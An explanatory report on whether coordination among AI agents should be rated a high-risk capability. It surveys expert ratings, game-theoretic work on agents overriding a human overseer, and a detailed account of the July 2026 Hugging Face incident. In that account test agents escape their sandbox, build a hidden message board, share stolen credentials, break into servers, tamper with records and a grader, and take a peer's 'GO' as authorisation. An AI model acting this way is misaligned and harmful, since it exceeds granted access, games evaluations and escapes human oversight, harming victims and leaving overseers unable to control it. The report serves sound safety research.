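# Multi-agent coordination as a high-risk capability of AI systems, and the evidence needed to rate it

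## What coordination among AI agents is and how a capability is rated

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human intervention. Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, with or without messages, so that the group does what the same agents would not do separately. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, directed several groups of agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared code repository. The simplest version of the instructions told the agents to form teams and work with each other. The groups then ran for twelve hours. The parts of a game depend on one another, so the work is hard to divide. For example, an agent that changes how the program stores a player's position can break the movement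 code that another agent has just finished.

Dividing up work and sharing findings would help AI agents commit fraud or carry out a break-in, just as it would help them play a game. Safety researchers therefore ask whether developers should test coordination as a dangerous capability, alongside skill in cyberattacks and knowledge of biological weapons, and how high to rank it among them.

### Agents, channels and arrangements

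Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome before starting again. The paper also cautions that words such as "plan" and "collude" describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply understanding or intent.

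Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the actions of one can affect the others. Anything that carries this effect is a channel. Forums, shared files, and public price lists are all channels. For example, a seller's agent can learn a rival's price from a public list and change its own, without either sending a message. Blocking messages between agents therefore does not rule out coordination.

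AI agents can be organized in several ways. In the most common commercial form, an agent called an orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to subagents, which report back. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian firms in mid-2026, found this pattern in coding tools and little deliberate coordination elsewhere. Anthropic's game-building agents worked as peers with one goal. A large group of such peers without a fixed leader is called a swarm. The difference matters for oversight because a swarm may have no single place where a person can read its plan, as they can with an orchestrator.

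Agents may also serve different principals (the people or organisations they act for). For example, a buyer's agent may haggle with a seller's agent. In these cases the agents' goals differ by design, and no single organisation can inspect or switch off the whole system.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used account of how such groups go wrong. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share the same objectives.

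Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

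Conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ. An outcome counts as conflict, even without hostility, if some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Suppose two agents fish one lake. Each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Overfishing earns an agent more whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both overfish and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested 15 language models on repeated shared-resource problems of this sort. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

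Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that the principals did not want. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins in markets with two competing stations rose by 28%, which Hammond and colleagues consider strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude at drivers' expense. Their definition of collusion also applies outside markets, to agents that share a goal and jointly do something their principals would forbid. A swarm of agents that breaks into a computer system on its own initiative is therefore colluding, even if every agent belongs to the same company.

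Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from what the agents' objectives reward, and a more capable agent pursues its objectives more effectively. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that common standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination but don't change the incentives that lead to conflict and collusion. It also argues that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards harmful behaviour whatever their safety training. That stronger claim depends on treating agents as maximisers of a fixed utility function, which language-model agents may only loosely resemble.

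There is some experimental support for the weaker claim. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which one model had to pass another a message hidden in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-2 could not do it. GPT-3.5 got a message through undetected 18% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 26% of the time. Three old models are weak evidence of a trend, but the results are in the direction we would expect if the argument is right.

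Besides the failures themselves, Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that make them likelier:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know what others do not
- network effects, where a small change in the connections alters the whole group's behaviour
- selection pressures, where competition favours undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops
- problems of commitment and trust
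- emergent agency, where a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has
- security weaknesses particular to groups of agents

Network effects include correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model or a context. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses a certain flaw one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in ten billion cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten miss it nearly one time in ten. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments found correlated choices among agents built on the same model. A thousand copies that make the same bad choice can look like a conspiracy even though none of them has adjusted to any other. They may do the same damage as a conspiracy, but cutting the communication channels between them would not prevent it.

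### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A group of agents that can do something harmful will not necessarily do it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a loss of human control over AI systems would require sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the systems the access and opportunity to do damage. Their argument covers only loss of control, but it extends fairly easily to coordination.

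*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensity as what it tends to do in deployment. The hidden-message experiment measured capability, since the researchers told the models to hide something. It does not show how often models would do so unasked. Opportunity covers an agent's access, the tools and permissions that come with it, and, for a group, the channels between its members.

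The harm occurs only when all three are present. Agents that are able and inclined to fix prices do no harm if none of them sets a price, and neither do agents that set a shop's prices and could collude but don't. A human instruction can replace propensity, however. When a criminal directs the group, the harm depends on whether the agents comply, not on what they would do unprompted.

A rough calculation shows how the factors combine. Suppose a group of agents has the access it needs for a harmful task in one run out of ten, attempts the task unprompted in one out of every thousand runs where it has that access, and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Harm then occurs in 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.8 of all runs, or 8 in 100,000. An operator who launches a million runs can expect about 80 harmful events.

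Capable agents can sometimes widen their own access, which the multiplication treats as fixed by the people who deploy them. *Guardrails Between Agents* observes that in many cybersecurity incidents of 2026 agents made contact through channels nobody had approved. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that separate runs of one model coordinated, and interfered with one another, through public code repositories. An estimate of opportunity that counts only the channels the designers provided will therefore be too low.

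### From likelihood and severity to a rating

A risk rating is a level given to a harm based on how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes this pairing from international safety standards, and some AI developers present it as a grid. The grid below is an illustration, not any organisation's official scale. "Likely" means at least a one-in-ten chance in a given year, "rare" means less than one in a thousand, and "possible" is everything in between.

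| | Limited harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Moderate | High | Critical |
| **Possible** | Low | Moderate | Critical |
| **Rare** | Low | Moderate | High |

The columns need boundaries too. The last column might begin at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which is how *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53.

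A grid like this contains a judgement about values as well as facts. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected cost, $100,000 a year. The grid rates the first moderate and the second high because whoever drew it gave extra weight to disasters. Another author could reasonably draw it differently.

Coordination has no single cell in a matrix of likelihood and severity, because it can contribute to very different harms. Price-fixing in one town's petrol market might be likely and limited, while a joint attack on a power grid might be rare and catastrophic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Rating coordination therefore means naming a particular harm and estimating how much coordination raises its likelihood or severity. The useful measure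 is the coordination gain, which is what a coordinating group achieves beyond what the same agents would achieve separately on the same budget. If a hundred agents working separately would have done equal damage, the high rating should go to their individual skill.

A threshold is a numerical or verbal limit that triggers a set response, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release, when a system crosses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often define thresholds through test results. This is practical because a test can be run before any harm occurs, but it makes the threshold a proxy for the risk. Definitions of the top label also vary. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves "critical" for "a qualitatively new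 threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Because this definition requires novelty, a familiar harm could fall in the worst corner of the grid without being rated critical.

### Four kinds of evidence

Expert judgement is the only direct way to compare harms that have not happened yet. The usual technique is the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive questionnaires and moves towards agreement, as 272 experts did for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agreement shows what informed people believe, but they may still be wrong, because specialists who read the same papers can share the same mistake.

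A real incident proves that capability, opportunity and either propensity or a human instruction came together at least once outside a laboratory. It doesn't show how often this happens, because calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable runs without an incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from three incidents within a year that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. Three incidents are enough to show that this can happen, but showing that it happens often would take more evidence.

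Controlled experiments can supply the denominator and isolate causes, because researchers can run the same agents with and without a communication channel and attribute the difference to coordination. Their main weakness is validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to and whether its result holds in real deployments. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Casper and colleagues report that the evaluation group Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. They also note that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst a system might do. A positive result in a well-built experiment is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored existing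 studies on their validity, found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, and attributed this to immature testing rather than to evidence that the risk is low.

Formal argument derives conclusions from stated assumptions, usually with game theory. If agents have identical preferences and can communicate, one can announce its action and the others can act accordingly, since none of them gains by lying or deviating. If a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, a classic theorem shows that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place, however clever the parties are. Results like these explain why greater capability should fix some coordination failures but not others. It takes an experiment to find out whether a given group of language-model agents has the preferences a theorem assumes.

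## Why experts treat coordination as a severe risk

In late 2025, 272 specialists rated 24 risks from AI. They did not put multi-agent risks among the five most severe, but some of them named these risks as a leading worry. Researchers can test the reasons those specialists gave, which makes the reasons more useful for a rating than the score.

### The Delphi survey

Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran the survey in three rounds from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panellists came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. After the first round, they saw how the others had answered and why, and could revise their own ratings. They rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. That category covers conflict and collusion, but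 also cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses and lack of trust between agents.

For each risk, panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that can't be measured in money, such as a global collapse of democracy. *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, shows how the points become a score, which is the average of the level numbers weighted by their points. A risk with 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points on levels 1 to 5 has a mean severity of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55. Where a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told panellists to go by the worst, so a market crash that killed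 nobody could still count as catastrophic if losses exceeded $100 billion.

Panellists rated the risks under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no new AI-specific safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts. The paper gives exact severity scores only for the top five risks and plots the rest in charts, but its text narrows the range in which the scores for multi-agent risks could fall.

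| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | at most 3.44 | roughly 5–20% | 5–10% |

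The bottom row follows from three statements in the paper. Multi-agent risks are outside the top five for severity. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five risks, not including multi-agent risks, were above 10%. Mitigations lowered no risk's chance of catastrophe by more than about ten percentage points, so the business-as-usual figure for multi-agent risks is at most around 20%. On a separate question, all panellists picked the three risks that concerned them most. The fifth-placed answer had a share of 21.6%, so at most that share can have chosen multi-agent risks.

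Ranking outside the top five is weak evidence that a risk is less severe, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth and the estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, for example, runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The paper notes that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Even the low end of the range for multi-agent risks is half that level.

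One of the panellists most worried about groups of agents expected people to lose track of millions of autonomous agents and to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. This panellist compared releasing them to releasing an invasive species. Another worried less about a single superhuman system suddenly emerging than about many agents dividing up work and exploiting weaknesses faster than people can intervene. A third asked who could audit one or two hundred linked agents spread over three continents.

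### What a survey of beliefs can add to a rating

A survey can compare harms that have not happened yet and show where informed people disagree. Here they disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are, which helps in deciding what to test first.

The panel's figures cannot be read as frequencies. If they were independent forecasts, 18 risks with a 10% chance each would imply an 85% chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does not claim this, and warns that the outcomes are probably correlated and that the numbers summarise belief. The figures may also be too high, because specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01%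 and 0.35% for 2030, although their definition of catastrophe was far stricter, at around 800 million deaths.

The survey also doesn't rate coordination separately, because its category combines agents that work together too well with agents that fail to work together at all. The panel finished its work before the most relevant incident so far, the attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The case for a high rating therefore has to rest on arguments, and there are four main ones.

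### Safe members do not guarantee a safe group

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when put together.

They start from a model with one agent, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or block the action. It wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If it waits, a perfectly rational human will block the action in the bad case, which raises the average to 1.5, so the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait for the human.

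Human error makes asking less attractive. Let the agent's estimate of the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratically the human decides. (At β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time.) Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An agent that is confident enough, or whose overseer is erratic enough, does not ask. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5.

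Now take two agents that each control one advertising campaign, under a single marketing manager. Each can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Since 0.48 is below the limit, either agent would ask if the other had scrapped its campaign. The table gives what each expects when both campaigns are live options, with the first agent's figure first. (Scrapping is always the worst choice, so it is left out.)

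| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First agent asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Suppose both agents start by asking the manager. The first agent can do slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39), because asking leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once it launches, the second agent also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). Neither then gains by switching back to asking, since the first would drop from −0.10 to −0.18. Both end up overriding the manager, with expected payoffs of −0.10 and 0.10 instead of the 0.39 and 0.40 they would expect if both asked.

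The effect depends on how much an agent thinks its action adds once the other has acted, not on the thin margins in this example. The same limit applies to that amount. Under the formula with these numbers, mutual override remains a stable outcome whenever each agent values its own campaign above 0.3 and the other's equally far below zero, whereas a lone agent would keep asking at values up to 0.5.

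Corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their individual values. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options and cancels out, however many agents there are. Small departures from this sum can break corrigibility. If doing both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action now expects it to add 0.55, and stops asking. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining two actions.

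The proof is about ideal agents that maximise expected value, know one another's beliefs, choose at the same time and cannot talk. If they could talk, they might agree to wait. The proof also assumes they can bypass the manager, a power that a real operator could try to withhold. So the result shows that testing agents one at a time cannot establish that a group will accept correction, but not how often groups of language models will refuse it.

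*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of real models on 12 business tasks. The tasks were given to single agents and to organisations of agents with different roles, all running on the same model. Ten tasks asked a consultancy for a proposal and came from cases in which US regulators had accused a company of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wants to raise its profits, a problem that the lender Countrywide had tackled through discriminatory loans. The other two were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

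With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, which for the proposals meant how closely they matched the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow. Refusals explain part of the ethics gap, because single agents refused more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored the organisations lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

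The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split the task, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole task. When an agent raised concerns, the others did not reply and left it off later emails. In one software run, an agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway.

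How far this generalises is unclear. When Shen et al. repeated the tests with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without colleagues, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

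This is good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members, but rather weak evidence that groups of current models usually do. Much of what went wrong was poor teamwork, such as ignored warnings and careless reviews, and better models may well make fewer of these mistakes. A bad business proposal is also far less serious than a catastrophe. The finding matters for a severe rating mainly because developers mostly run safety tests on single agents. In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation found only two exceptions in the system cards that developers publish with their models: some basic tests of group capability for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated contest between vending businesses.

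### Pooled skills and findings

A group of agents can combine what its members know. Suppose a break-in requires flaws in three parts of a system, and each of three agents has found one. They can get in only by sharing what they found. Something like this seems to have happened in the July 2026 attack, where agents used exploits that others had posted to a hidden message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks the attack might have failed without this sharing.

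One way to test whether sharing helps is to give a single agent the whole group's computing budget. With three times as long to work, that agent might find all three flaws itself, in which case sharing added nothing. Anthropic made a similar comparison and found that swarms discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that used the same number of tokens (units of text, used here to measure computing effort). This result is evidence against the simple form of the argument that sharing helps agents find more flaws.

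The foundation replies that searching for vulnerabilities is a poor test of the benefit of coordination. If a flaw sits in one piece of code, an agent that reads that piece will find it without help, but a real attack often has to chain several flaws together. Language models also rarely connect findings from different fields unless prompted, even when they have the knowledge, and a message from another agent can be that prompt. This is a plausible explanation of where a gain might appear, but showing that there is one would take an experiment on chained attacks with equal budgets.

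The foundation also speculates that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than a typical rogue agent, because an agent that can reach its goal alone has little reason to recruit others. The only large case, in July, gives this mixed support. The agents do seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck, but the group never pursued anything more ambitious than finding the answers to a test.

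### Copies that fail together

Suppose an operator runs a thousand agents, and each misbehaves on one day in a thousand. If their failures are independent, about one agent misbehaves on a typical day, and the other 999 can catch it. If a single trigger makes them all misbehave at once, none misbehaves on most days, but on the day the trigger occurs, no well-behaved agents are left to raise an alarm.

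The Cooperative AI Foundation describes two ways harmful coordination could arise. A harmful idea might spread from agent to agent through messages, or something in a shared environment, such as a line in a code repository that every agent reads, might trigger harmful behavior in each of them separately. Neither requires the model to have a lasting hidden goal, so a developer that calls a model safe because it shows no consistent aims across situations would miss both.

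There is less evidence for this argument than for the others. The foundation itself cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent. It also concedes that the agents in July probably found the message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their similar behaviour may owe as much to a common starting point as to their influence on each other. Shared failures have one advantage for safety, because testing any one copy can reveal a weakness that all of them have, but only if the test includes the trigger, which testers may not have thought to try.

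Even if the argument is right, a rating of coordination should cover only the spread of behaviour between agents. A monitor built on a different company's model might help against copies that react separately to the same line of code.

### Acting faster than people can respond

Suppose an attack takes one agent 200 hours of work, and the target company needs a day to notice and respond. A single agent would need more than eight days and would probably be caught. A hundred agents that divided the work perfectly would finish in two hours, before the company could respond. They would use the same total computation and do nothing that a single agent couldn't do.

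This makes it harder to measure coordination gain, the advantage a group has over separate agents on the same budget. If the budget counts only tokens, the comparison above shows no gain, so a fair test has to limit time as well.

The argument is limited by how far work can be divided. If half of those 200 hours consists of steps that must be done in sequence, a hundred agents still need 101 hours, which gives the company four days. Some harms also depend on processes that extra agents cannot speed up, such as a laboratory culture or a bank transfer. If the work divides into fully separate pieces, adding agents speeds it up without any coordination. Coordination matters most when agents can work in parallel but have to pass on results as they go. Defenders can use groups of agents too, though an attacker that acts first may need only a few hours' lead.

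The argument from speed is strong for attacks on computer systems and markets, where actions take seconds, and weaker for most physical harms. It also seems to depend less than the other arguments on agents being misaligned, since a group that follows a criminal's orders is just as fast as a misaligned one.

### Does coordination only amplify other risks?

One panellist in the Delphi survey objected that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". On this view, a coordinated break-in is a cyberattack, a thousand agents arguing for one candidate are a persuasion campaign, and a team automating research belongs under AI research, all of which developers already rate. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 2%, and groups of agents account for three quarters of it. A risk register that lists 2% under cyberattacks and another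 1.5% under coordination makes the total look like 3.5% instead of 2%. The extra entry could also draw effort away from defences that work, because securing a hospital's computers protects it from both lone agents and groups.

This objection is correct about how harm adds up, but the 2% includes the contribution of groups only if whoever estimated it looked at groups. An estimate based on tests of single agents might be 0.5%, which would leave out the other 1.5%. The objection holds only if the existing ratings are complete, and system cards report almost no group tests, which suggests that they are not.

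A capability that amplifies other risks can still deserve a high rating. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel gave the highest chance of catastrophe to "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes skill in cyberattacks, persuasion and AI research. It did so even though the category overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, as the paper acknowledges, and does harm only through misuse, misalignment or accident. A factor that raises several risks can be worth managing in one place, since a single measure, such as a monitor on the channels between agents, could lower all of them. Someone who considered only cyberattacks would see only part of that benefit and might decide the monitor wasn't worthwhile.

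A few harms also fit poorly into the existing risk categories. For example, two agents might override their manager because neither trusts the other's project, which involves no cyberattack or persuasion. This could be classed as misalignment, but testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. The objection is therefore a good reason not to count coordination as a separate quantity of harm, but it doesn't justify leaving coordination untested. Whether coordination should also have its own threshold depends partly on how large the gains from it turn out to be.

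## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the break-in, without anyone telling them to do either.

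Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion and its own response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described how the agents worked together and the reasons they gave. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI could redact confidential details from their report.

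### A message board in a software store

Most of the agents were supposed to have no internet access. They installed software from Artifactory, a store of approved packages that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Many agents shared one copy of the store, and each could leave text there that the others could read, although nobody had designed the store as a communication channel.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began to write their own. This first message board required no hacking, because the agents used only the login that OpenAI had given them. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using information that other agents had posted.

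OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store, and the next day a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to agents using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which wiped the board. The leaders of the response did not realise how much the communication between agents mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July.

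The model behind most of the July attack had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI's agents had therefore discovered one another before July, and the model may already have learned that a shared store is a good place to look for help.

### From a request for help to a break-in

The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

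By the afternoon of 8 July, some agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt store. Late that evening, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas in a new place, which became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information. They could have submitted it and passed. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not have one, so the attack did not raise their scores.

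This mistake largely explains why the agents targeted Hugging Face. They hoped it held records of earlier test runs, which might show how the grader worked. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 sets of credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Early the next morning the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face's machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

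A large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. The other agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about its own data, unaware that its agents were the intruders. Agents had also begun targeting OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and unusual account activity finally set off an alert, which led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and announced its role the next day. It then shut down the research model and paused part of its training of new models.

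On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. This shows that agents can coordinate with little contact, and that deleting a message board does not help much if agents have left tools elsewhere.

The main counts differ in how firmly the evidence supports them.

| What Wijk and colleagues counted | Figure | Basis |
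|---|---|---|
| Agents launched | Tens of thousands | OpenAI withheld the exact number |
| Agents that used the main board | About 1,200 | Text search for the board's address in transcripts |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | An AI model's classification of the transcripts |
| Messages on the main board | About 63,000 | Pattern matching on a copy of the board |
| Files on the main board | About 6,000 | Reassembly of files that agents had posted in pieces |

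The figure of more than 70,000 items in most accounts combines the last two rows with a few thousand entries that were hard to classify. It excludes a small amount of traffic on other channels.

### How the agents divided the work

Agents used more than half of their messages to share information or ideas, and over a quarter to ask questions or make requests. They posted credentials, working tools and backups of their notes. They also offered to help each other, and agents with identical tasks formed teams.

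When PHASEONE10841 was running low on budget, it handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more budget left. The successor became the board's main organiser. It set other agents to work on swapping the program they had to attack for an easier one, altering the record of their own actions, and interfering with the grader. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

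The agents called themselves a swarm, and the word fits in that they had no fixed leader. Different agents took over coordination once the attack on Hugging Face began, and another became prominent after those agents had stopped. But at any moment a few agents did much of the organising, so someone reading the board could have learned a good deal about the group's plans from those agents' posts.

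The agents also developed rules under which an agent could claim a job as its owner, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a team had placed a substitute program in the store and made one agent its owner. The program disappeared and the owner did not respond. A second agent had a backup copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the second agent.

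Other attempts to coordinate went badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes step and then went ahead. Agents overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. At least one still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

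Working together helped most clearly when some agents gave up their own chances of success to help others. Submitting an answer ends an agent's run, so an agent that watches the grader at work cannot use what it learns, but other agents can. Agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after they had finished. Others tried experiments that could ruin their own task, sometimes under pressure from agents whose job was to recruit volunteers. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its score was already lost and that the experiment could save hundreds of others.

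A larger budget would not have solved this problem for a lone agent, because the obstacle was the order of events. That makes it better evidence of a coordination gain than the break-in, which a single agent might have managed with enough time. The gain was small, however. The best of these experiments that Wijk and colleagues could follow to the end revealed only the beginning of the command that started the grader, and by 13 July nobody on the board had found a general way to fool the grader.

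### Why agents went along

Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had an AI model tag the reasons each gave for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
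| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

So most agents thought the attack might help them pass their own test. Wijk and colleagues did not check these tags in detail, and they also often saw agents help others without benefiting themselves. They did not notice any agents free-riding, which would mean using the others' discoveries while spending their whole budget on their own task.

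Some agents treated the board as an authority. One of them paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent, which also had no right to attack Hugging Face, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

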